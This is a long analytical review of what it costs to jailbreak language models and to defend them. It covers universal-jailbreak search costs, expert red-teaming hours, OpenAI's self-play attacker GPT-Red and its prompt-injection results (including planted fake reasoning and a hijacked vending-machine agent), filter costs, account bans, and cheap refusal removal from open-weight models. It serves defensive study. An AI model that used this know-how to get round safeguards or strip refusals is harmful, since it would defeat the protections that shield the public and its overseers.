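The estimate is "over $14,200" for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on all four models. There were no successes in these cases, so the formula would give an infinite price. Timm and colleagues instead use the highest success rate still reasonably consistent with finding nothing. They interpret the result as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

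The figure is a lower bound on the average cost of searching by random selection from this family of static attacks. An attacker who is lucky or has a better method could spend much less. If the family contains no universal jailbreak for a model, this search won't find one, however much the attacker spends.

The exact figure of $14,200 is also somewhat suspect. The formula multiplies by each model's own price per attempt, yet the result is the same for four models with different prices. It is also the same for attackers who screen and those who don't, although screening should make an unsuccessful search up to 13 times cheaper. The description of the formula explains neither match. It is safer to read these entries as "much more than Grok or Gemini, by this method" than as a price.

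### Missed jailbreaks, adaptive attacks and labour

FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, which makes a 75% bar harder to reach than it sounds. If the misses were random, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail, and an attack would have to work on about 98% to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, even an attack that worked every time would average only 67%.

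The misses can't be entirely random, because ten of the expert's attacks passed the biology test on the older Grok 4.3. But Grok and Gemini probably have more universal jailbreaks than the test found, and the judge, as well as the filters, may partly explain the missing biology results. The true error rate may also be higher than 23.6%. It was 28.5% before reviewers relabelled the responses on which the judge and the human labeller had disagreed, and rechecking only disagreements can lower the measured rate but not raise it.

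The judge's mistakes don't seem to explain why some models resisted the attacks. Human reviewers also read 200 randomly chosen responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and after the second review none counted as a jailbreak.

The test's lack of adaptive attacks matters more. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. For example, Timm and colleagues left out Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute had introduced in February 2026 to attack the best-defended systems.

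Static tests can make a model look much safer than it is. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with iterative attacks over several messages on 15 closed models. With iterative attacks, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5. It rose by more than 54 percentage points on both Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1. On three Amazon models, the iterative attacks succeeded less often than the single-message ones, so no fixed correction can convert a static result into an adaptive one.

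FAR.AI's prices also cover only API charges. Random search on Grok took at least 40,000 calls, so each call cost at most about 9 cents, and confirming one candidate in one domain cost less than $10. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain on Grok, so someone with the same skill would pay xAI very little. Nearly all the cost would be the person's time, which Timm and colleagues don't report. If writing the 500 attacks took 40 hours at an assumed $200 an hour, the labour would cost $8,000, or about $21 per jailbreak.

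An attacker starting from nothing would also have to build the toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without it, their figures show how hard the models are to break relative to one another, not the cost of an attack. The figures also leave out the cost of accounts. With random search, the first stage alone took more than 600 hostile calls for each universal jailbreak found on Grok and about 2,200 on Gemini, and any of those calls could have triggered a ban.

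### Jailbreaks of the models that held

Other testers and attackers have broken Fable 5 and recent OpenAI models, sometimes quickly.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique for Fable 5 had prompted US export controls before the FAR.AI test. Fable 5 returned around the start of July with a new classifier, a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its result applies to a system that Anthropic had just strengthened in response to a real attack.

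FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But the UK AI Security Institute had found one in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. FAR.AI may have found no universal jailbreak because of these updates, or because its static attacks were too weak. At the assumed $200 an hour, the institute's six hours would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200 bound for GPT-5.5's successor.

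That successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had more testing than any earlier OpenAI release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (converted to hours on an Nvidia A100 processor) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is over $700,000 of computing. Yet the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article about the system card by the security company Penligent. The jailbreaks worked for long agentic tasks such as finding software flaws, and didn't appear to make the model worse at them. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported, so FAR.AI again tested a model after its developer had fixed known weaknesses.

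A fix for one jailbreak may not stop the next. If experts found a new one in every round, they could probably find another after launch. Breaking GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore cost closer to a few days of a specialist's time than to $14,200 of random search. But few people have that skill, and the institute's staff also work with the developers, so they presumably don't risk losing their accounts.

### Expert hours

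In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most widely quoted evidence that attacks are getting harder. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Each jailbreak got the system to comply with most of the harmful requests.

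At $200 an hour, the cost would have risen from about $33 to at least $1,400. This 40-fold increase is mostly because the tester found and applied a publicly known weakness on the earlier system but needed a new jailbreak for the later one. A developer can cause such an increase by blocking attacks that are already public, and there is no reason to expect another 40-fold increase from the next six months of work.

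The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the rise as happening "between model generations". AISI says only that the two were leading systems and doesn't name them. Elsewhere it reports large differences between providers, so if the two systems came from different companies, some of the increase may reflect who built each one rather than when it was built.

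AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its standard is stricter than FAR.AI's in one way, because it requires answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

The expert time needed to break a single model also varies widely with the kind of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at AISI, puts it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences to developers, who may build a filter for only one kind of misuse, and to the subject itself, which is easier to block if it has few innocent uses.

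The 2026 results concern cyber misuse, so they can't extend the 40-fold comparison into a trend. Breaking GPT-5.5 took six hours, close to the seven hours for biology the year before, which might mean that OpenAI's cyber safeguards had caught up with the best biological ones. This doesn't suggest that the best-defended systems now take days or weeks to break.

### Automation compared with manual attacks

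Attacks would need fewer hours of expert work if software could do that work instead. The largest dataset covering both manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode where users try to break AI systems set up as puzzles. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (April 2025), Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

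The 22-point gap in success rates between automated and manual attacks doesn't measure what automation adds, because users chose their own methods. Only 5.2% of them, about 87 people, automated anything, and someone who can write an attack script is probably a better attacker even without one. If those 87 would have solved 69.5% of their challenges by hand, the data would look the same.

The choice of challenge also matters, because users have more reason to write a script for a puzzle that can be solved by systematic trial and error. Mulla and colleagues found that automation did best on those puzzles. Some people may also have worked out a solution by hand and then automated the last part, in which case the success counts as automated even though a person found the solution. A success rate also doesn't include the number of calls, so a script may solve more challenges but cost more per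 success.

Manual attackers were often about five times faster than automated ones when they did succeed, mainly on challenges that needed creative reasoning. A fair test would randomly assign the same people to work with or without automation and record their hours and calls.

FAR.AI's results come closer to separating the effect of skill from that of automation, because the same software ran both the random attacks and those an expert specified. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, making the expert's attacks 12 times as likely to be universal. On Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%, a 26-fold difference. Only one expert took part, so another might have done much better or worse.

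### Cheap attacks and rising effort

Grok is cheap to attack while other systems take hours of expert work because the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much its developer has invested in them. AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, meaning exam scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the filter monitoring it is too weak to follow the conversation.

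AISI's comparison seems to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found that stronger targets resist attacks better. Their experiments compared each target with the attacker model and mostly measured the resistance of the models themselves. AISI pooled models whose developers made very different efforts to protect them, and those differences can easily outweigh the effect of capability.

Timm and colleagues say that the strongest safeguards they tested seem to come from more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic introduced its filters for dangerous requests with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed a layered system with ChatGPT Agent that July. Newer models don't get this protection automatically. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the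 same or rose.

Two commercial sources support the view that models differ widely in how hard they are to break. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), a monthly ranking by the security vendor F5, placed Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put an attacker's chance of getting chemical-weapons help in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 on average for Astra and 18 for Neon. These figures are for single successes, not universal jailbreaks, so they are no basis for updating FAR.AI's prices, but they suggest that the number of attempts needed to break the newest closed models still differs by a factor of about four.

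An attacker can choose the cheapest adequate model, so the rising effort needed to break the best-defended models matters only for misuse that needs those models. Misuse in biology may not always need them. FAR.AI's four-model test found no universal static attack in that domain, but its *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain, including biology. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, and it worked unchanged. The fixed cost of a jailbreak was therefore close to zero for anyone whose plans DeepSeek-V4-Pro is good enough to help with.

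## What defenders spend and what it buys

Cheap attacks are also useful to a developer that hosts its own model, because it can train the model to resist each attack that works. At the 7 to 29 cents per jailbreak that Gautam and colleagues reported, 100,000 examples would cost $7,000 to $29,000. Keeping the examples useful is harder than paying for them. Wallace and colleagues observe that a model trained on a limited set of attacks quickly learns those patterns but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The developer therefore needs attacks that change as the model improves, and OpenAI built GPT-Red to supply them.

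### Training an attacker and its targets together

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train at the same time. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code. OpenAI mostly adapted tasks it already used to train its models instead of writing new ones. The software picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a search result or an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defending model, and revises it based on the result. Automated checks throw out any final attack that a real outsider couldn't have carried out. The defending model then encounters the attack partway through its task.

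GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack achieves its goal. The defending model earns one if it resists the attack and also finishes the original task, so it earns nothing for abandoning a task that looks suspicious. The software then updates both models and repeats the process. Once the defenders have learned to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find another.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. In an experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests the attacker had learned to target each model's own weaknesses.

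Training started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. In their smaller experiments, defenders that faced an attacker trained through self-play became resistant faster and ended up more resistant than defenders that faced an ordinary model instructed to attack, even when that model could test and revise its drafts.

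Self-play also produced attacks that OpenAI hadn't seen before. An early version of GPT-Red learned to plant text imitating the target's private reasoning, which the target treated as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%.

### The 2025 prompt-injection challenge

In a public competition in late 2025, people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target to test GPT-Red, which hadn't seen them in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red.

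Some of that lead comes from being able to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could try its drafts first. Wallace and colleagues also warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would miss.

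When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded (3.77% against the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol). The 84% counts scenarios rather than attempts, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% success rate would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives lower attack success rates for the two cheaper models in the family, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so the most capable model wasn't the most resistant. Direct attacks by the user succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic notes that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a real breach.

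An attacker with new ideas would probably do better than these figures suggest. To test this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also held back some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Scoring errors meant no model could reach 100% on some tests, but many of the attacks evidently still worked. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, but those attacks were old and weren't adapted to it.

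Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. The gap in jailbreak training shows in the results: when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters, it found the model about as resistant to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. So this very large investment greatly improved resistance to prompt injection but brought little or no improvement in the model's own resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests. The prompt-injection tests also left out the other safeguards used in public deployment, so a real attacker should succeed less often than in the tests.

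### Results on the next model

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacker's success rate therefore fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, and it needed an average of about 480 attempts per success, up from about 27.

An outside test by the company Gray Swan found a smaller improvement. It used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's own competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, roughly a threefold drop. Converting OpenAI's figures to 15 independent attempts gives a drop from 44% to 3%, about 14-fold.

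The comparison is rough because the tests used different attacks and scenarios, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. But a model trained against GPT-Red and related attackers should do especially well when GPT-Red is also used to test it. The threefold improvement is probably the better guide to what an unfamiliar attacker would face.

Astra also became harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that the model resisted attackers that adapt over several messages better than earlier models did, and that these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training.

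### Attack computing against training computing

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much more computing an attacker needs when a developer uses more for training, which OpenAI's results don't show. They mostly studied models that sort text into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. In each round of adversarial training, they used GCG, the gradient search, to create 200 new attacks on the current model, then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

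For each amount of training, the researchers estimated the computing an attacker would need to succeed 2% of the time. The relationship was roughly:

attack computing needed = constant × (training computing)^s

If s is 1, an attacker has to double their computing each time the defender doubles theirs. For every model size in the study, s was below 1, so attackers gained more than defenders from the same proportional increase in computing. With a hypothetical s of 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much computing forces the attacker to use only twice as much.

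Attackers can still use as much compute as defenders in total, or more. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of the model's original training compute succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used 0.001% cut the attack's success rate to under 10%. That is ten times as much compute as the attack used, but GCG ran a new search for each message, so an attacker would use the same amount after ten messages. The defender trains the model once and is protected against every later attack of that kind. A reusable attack would remove much of this advantage, because the attacker would also run the search only once.

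Larger models were also harder to attack for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues argue that attack could eventually cost more than defence if this trend continues. Their argument relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest model they adversarially trained had about 12 billion parameters.

How much the training helped defenders depended heavily on whether the attacks were familiar. Training against GCG also protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds up its text one token at a time. But GCG had always placed its text at the end of the message, and when the researchers moved it to the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted. The value of s was also lower against new kinds of attack. However, GCG uses a lot of compute to make training examples, and Howe and colleagues note that a more efficient method might shift the balance towards defenders.

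### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use more compute while the model is answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before replying, without training them on the attacks. When the rules were clear, for example when a web page contained an instruction the model should ignore, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero.

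Longer reasoning didn't help when it was debatable whether an answer broke the rules. An attacker model could often reword a harmful request to sound legitimate, and it usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the model's policies, since much of the information had innocent uses.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it would reason. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning settings, about 16 at each of the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest. The settings are identified only by number, so the results don't show how much extra computing it took to double the attackers' work.

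*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for 12 open-weight models. Raising the reasoning limit of one model, QwQ-32B, from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of prompt injections it resisted from about 35% to 75%. An attacker would then need four attempts per success instead of about 1.5, so a 160-fold increase in the reasoning limit increased the attacker's work only 2.6-fold. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

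Longer reasoning improves ordinary answers as well as security, so a developer that already pays for it gets the extra security at no added cost. For a developer that wants only the security, it is poor value, because the developer pays for it on every request and most requests are harmless.

Longer reasoning can even help an attacker who can read it. As the limit on reasoning length rose, the share of prompt-injection tests in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of malicious content fell from about 90% to below 20%. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. For example, a secret key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer omits it.

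Training and reasoning seem to work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a 2025 paper, found that extra reasoning added more protection to models that were already resistant, such as those trained on attacks. It concluded that a little training of this kind improves the return on later spending on reasoning.

### What filters cost

Filters also add to the cost of every request. Anthropic's first major system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a difference of only about 19 refusals.

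*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals that the model produces anyway as it writes. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate filter with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations. The probe checks all traffic and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a full classifier, which reads the request and reply together. The probe can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because a suspicious score leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

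The table compares the new system with three earlier designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to previous generation | Real traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate filters for requests and replies) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
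| One filter reading request and reply together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Production system (probe, then filter) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

If the previous generation added 23.7% to computing costs, as the 2025 system did, the production system would add about 0.8%. A developer that spends $100 million on running its models would then pay about $830,000 for filtering instead of $23.7 million.

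The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own measurement of the previous generation to 0.05%. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. A rate of 0.05% means one refusal in every 2,000 requests, and some of the refused requests were presumably real attempts at misuse.

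The evidence on resistance is also less certain than the evidence on cost. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. Even if the new system were no better, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Still, the results suggest that Anthropic cut the cost of filtering by more than 95% without making the system easier to break.

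Testers worked an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. At an assumed $200 an hour, the successful search cost $6,000 and all the searches together cost about $347,000. The larger figure is closer to what an attacker of average skill should expect to spend, because most people who searched found nothing.

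The best attackers may need much less time. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered under the earlier two-filter design either, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

Filters can also make a successful jailbreak less useful by forcing attackers to disguise requests and answers. Two disguises aimed at the previous generation of filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Zhu and colleagues found much smaller losses with the best jailbreaks on newer models, so this benefit may not last.

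### Monitoring and account bans

The cost of other safeguards is harder to estimate because developers publish fewer figures. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This option limits the harm from a wrong refusal, but a security researcher who needs the stronger model is still worse off.

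With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all use of the model with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitoring mainly targets misbehaviour by the model itself, so only part of the cost counts as defence against attackers. OpenAI also looks for abuse that has already happened and tries to disrupt the people responsible.

Account bans do most to raise the cost of long searches. In Anthropic's test, it took 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk jailbreak. At a 1% chance of a ban per attempt and $20 per new account, as in the earlier example, a search of that length would cost nearly $40,000 in accounts. At a 0.1% chance, it would cost nearly $4,000. Reusing the finished jailbreak would still add only cents.

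Bans take little computing, but staff have to handle appeals, and a mistaken ban can lose the developer a paying customer. Bans are much less useful against prompt injection, because someone who plants instructions on a web page may not have an account with the developer, and the account that carries out the attack belongs to the victim.

### Which side automation favours

Defenders' first advantage is private access to the target model. During its search, GPT-Red often had access to everything the target did and the probabilities it assigned to each token, while outsiders usually see much less.

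A developer that hosts its model can fix a weakness for everyone at once, but it loses this advantage when it releases the model's weights. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses an automated attacker to find ways to hijack its browser agent and fix them before criminals use them. If developers find most weaknesses first, cheaper attacks help them more than they help criminals.

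OpenAI also argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that it can place safeguards at each one. If an attacker needs four successes and has a 20% chance of each, the chance of completing the chain is 0.16%. But this assumes the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak that works at the first step may well work at the other three.

Attackers arguably have the advantage because they need only one weakness, while a developer has to protect against all of them without refusing too many ordinary requests. Attackers can also wait for stronger open-weight models, which the capability-gap curve suggests will be better at attacking a target that hasn't changed. OpenAI's experience supports this, since GPT-Red broke even the earlier models that had trained on its predecessors' attacks.

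Scale helps attackers in prompt injection, where one planted text can reach many victims. If a million agents read a malicious page and 0.21% follow its instructions, the attacker hijacks 2,100. In practice, a single attack may work on nearly all of them or on none, because agents built on the same model tend to share its weaknesses.

The evidence suggests that well-funded developers of hosted models have the advantage against attacks similar to those they have trained on, especially prompt injection, but that attackers have it when the attack is new or the rule is unclear.

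### If attackers get comparable tools

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considers it too dangerous to share. OpenAI has tested GPT-Red against models that trained on its attacks, which gives some idea of what would happen if it leaked. Someone with a copy would need about 480 attempts per success against Astra, and probably more without OpenAI's private access. GPT-Red's 84% success rate against GPT-5.1 suggests that models that never trained against it would be in much more danger. A leak might therefore hurt smaller developers more than OpenAI.

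A different attacker of similar strength would be a greater threat to OpenAI, because its models wouldn't have trained on that attacker's methods. GPT-5.6's 50–89% resistance to held-out attacks is a better guide to that threat than its results against familiar attacks.

Training such an attacker would be difficult without private access to the target. Self-play takes a huge number of trial attacks, and an outsider would have to buy each one from the developer and avoid being banned. They could practise on open-weight models, but the attacks might not transfer. Private access would therefore give the developer an advantage even if both sides had the same software and computing budget.

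It would be worth less if attackers could build a close copy of their target. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An outside attacker might struggle to build a simulation that matches the real system as closely as this one did. But many companies build agents from the same commercial models and standard tools, so a good copy may not be hard to make.

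Developers would still be able to patch, but the value of patching depends on how quickly they can do it. Suppose attackers find a new working attack every 30 days and the developer takes two days to notice and fix each one. The system is then open to attack about 7% of the time. If better tools let attackers find one every five days, that share rises to 40%, unless the developer can also patch faster. Automation can speed up the search for a fix, but the developer first has to notice the attack. An attacker who uses an attack on only a few valuable targets may go undetected for months.

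## Open-weight release decisions

Patching, filtering and banning all require the developer to control access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control, because anyone can download the model, change it and pass it on, and the developer can't recall the copies.

### How release changes an attacker's costs

A developer's filters run on its own servers, so people who run their own copy of an open-weight model don't have to use them. They also have no account that the developer could ban, so they can search for a successful attack for as long as they can pay for computing time, and nobody else can see them doing it.

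Reusable attacks also last longer against open-weight models, because the developer can't patch the copies people have downloaded. The developer can fix the flaw in its next model, but attackers can still use a universal jailbreak on the old one.

Attackers may not need a jailbreak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards hardly hindered testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeat attempts.

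An attacker still has to pay to run the model, but the price can be low. A long simulated network attack used 100 million tokens and cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. Someone who rents processors to run a private copy would probably pay more per token unless they kept the processors busy.

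### What it costs to remove refusals

Someone with the weights can also change the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The quickest techniques, known as abliteration, edit the weights directly. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports processing times of about 2 to 45 minutes per model, depending on the tool. On a processor that rents for $2 an hour, 45 minutes costs $1.50. The two least damaging tools lowered scores on a school mathematics test by an average of only 0.13 and 0.28 percentage points.

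Larger models cost more to modify, but not much more. *Kimi K2.5*, a summary of an independent safety evaluation of Moonshot AI's open-weight model of the same name, describes a red-teamer who cut the model's refusal rate from 100% to 5% while preserving its core abilities. The work took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing, for a total of under $2,500 if labour is assumed to cost $200 an hour.

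Only one person has to pay this. If they publish the modified model and 10,000 people use it, the cost is less than 25 cents per user. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public, so most attackers only need to download one.

The evidence is mixed on whether removing refusals makes a model less capable. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models before and after a simple edit of this kind and found that scores generally fell on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning problems. The paper attributes the drop to refusal and general ability partly sharing the same internal signals. Wallace and colleagues instead used further training to bring one model's refusals close to zero, without lowering its score on the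 same graduate-level science test. An attacker who needs a model's full reasoning ability may therefore have to pay for further training, which costs more than a direct edit.

Newer open models aren't consistently harder to modify. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases, giving each model the same search budget and counting how many harmful requests it still refused afterwards. Some of the newer releases kept more of their refusals than their predecessors, and others kept fewer. One of the methods was run only once per model, so small differences may be due to chance. But the results show no sign of a steady rise in difficulty like the one AISI reported for the best-defended hosted systems.

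### Attempts to make tampering expensive

Retraining (fine-tuning) a model on harmful material is another way to undo its safeguards. Researchers measure a safeguard's resistance by counting the steps needed to undo it, where each step is one update to the model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that attackers have consistently needed only dozens of steps to undo the best safeguards added after a model's main training. These safeguards include "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget what it has learned.

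A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version used a small classifier to select which of the flagged documents to keep.

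O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers they had removed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards, and filtering did no visible harm to their other abilities. The models also kept their resistance when the researchers retrained them on harmless text, which quickly disabled another safeguard called circuit breaking. Companies routinely retrain open models on their own documents and could remove a safeguard by accident.

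Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs $68 at $2 per processor-hour. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount in the models' original training. The experiment therefore shows that filtering defeats an attacker with about $70 of computing and a good collection of papers, but a serious attacker could spend a thousand times as much.

The defender's cost was also modest. Filtering took less than 1% as much arithmetic as training, although it occupied 80 processors for a day and a half, which would cost about $5,800 at the same price. A developer pays this once per dataset and can reuse the filtered data for later models.

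Filtering training data has a more basic weakness, which is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Such an attacker has to find the right text first, so a filtered model saves them less work than one trained on that information.

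A milder filter may achieve little. Before training its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that halving.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the Deep Ignorance result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They retrained the same models on a biology benchmark for 293 steps. Without preparation, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions used for retraining, while the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. After a cheap preparatory change that did not alter its answers, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A similar change made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than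 the unprepared filtered model, even though the unfiltered model's training data included everything the filter removes. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering.

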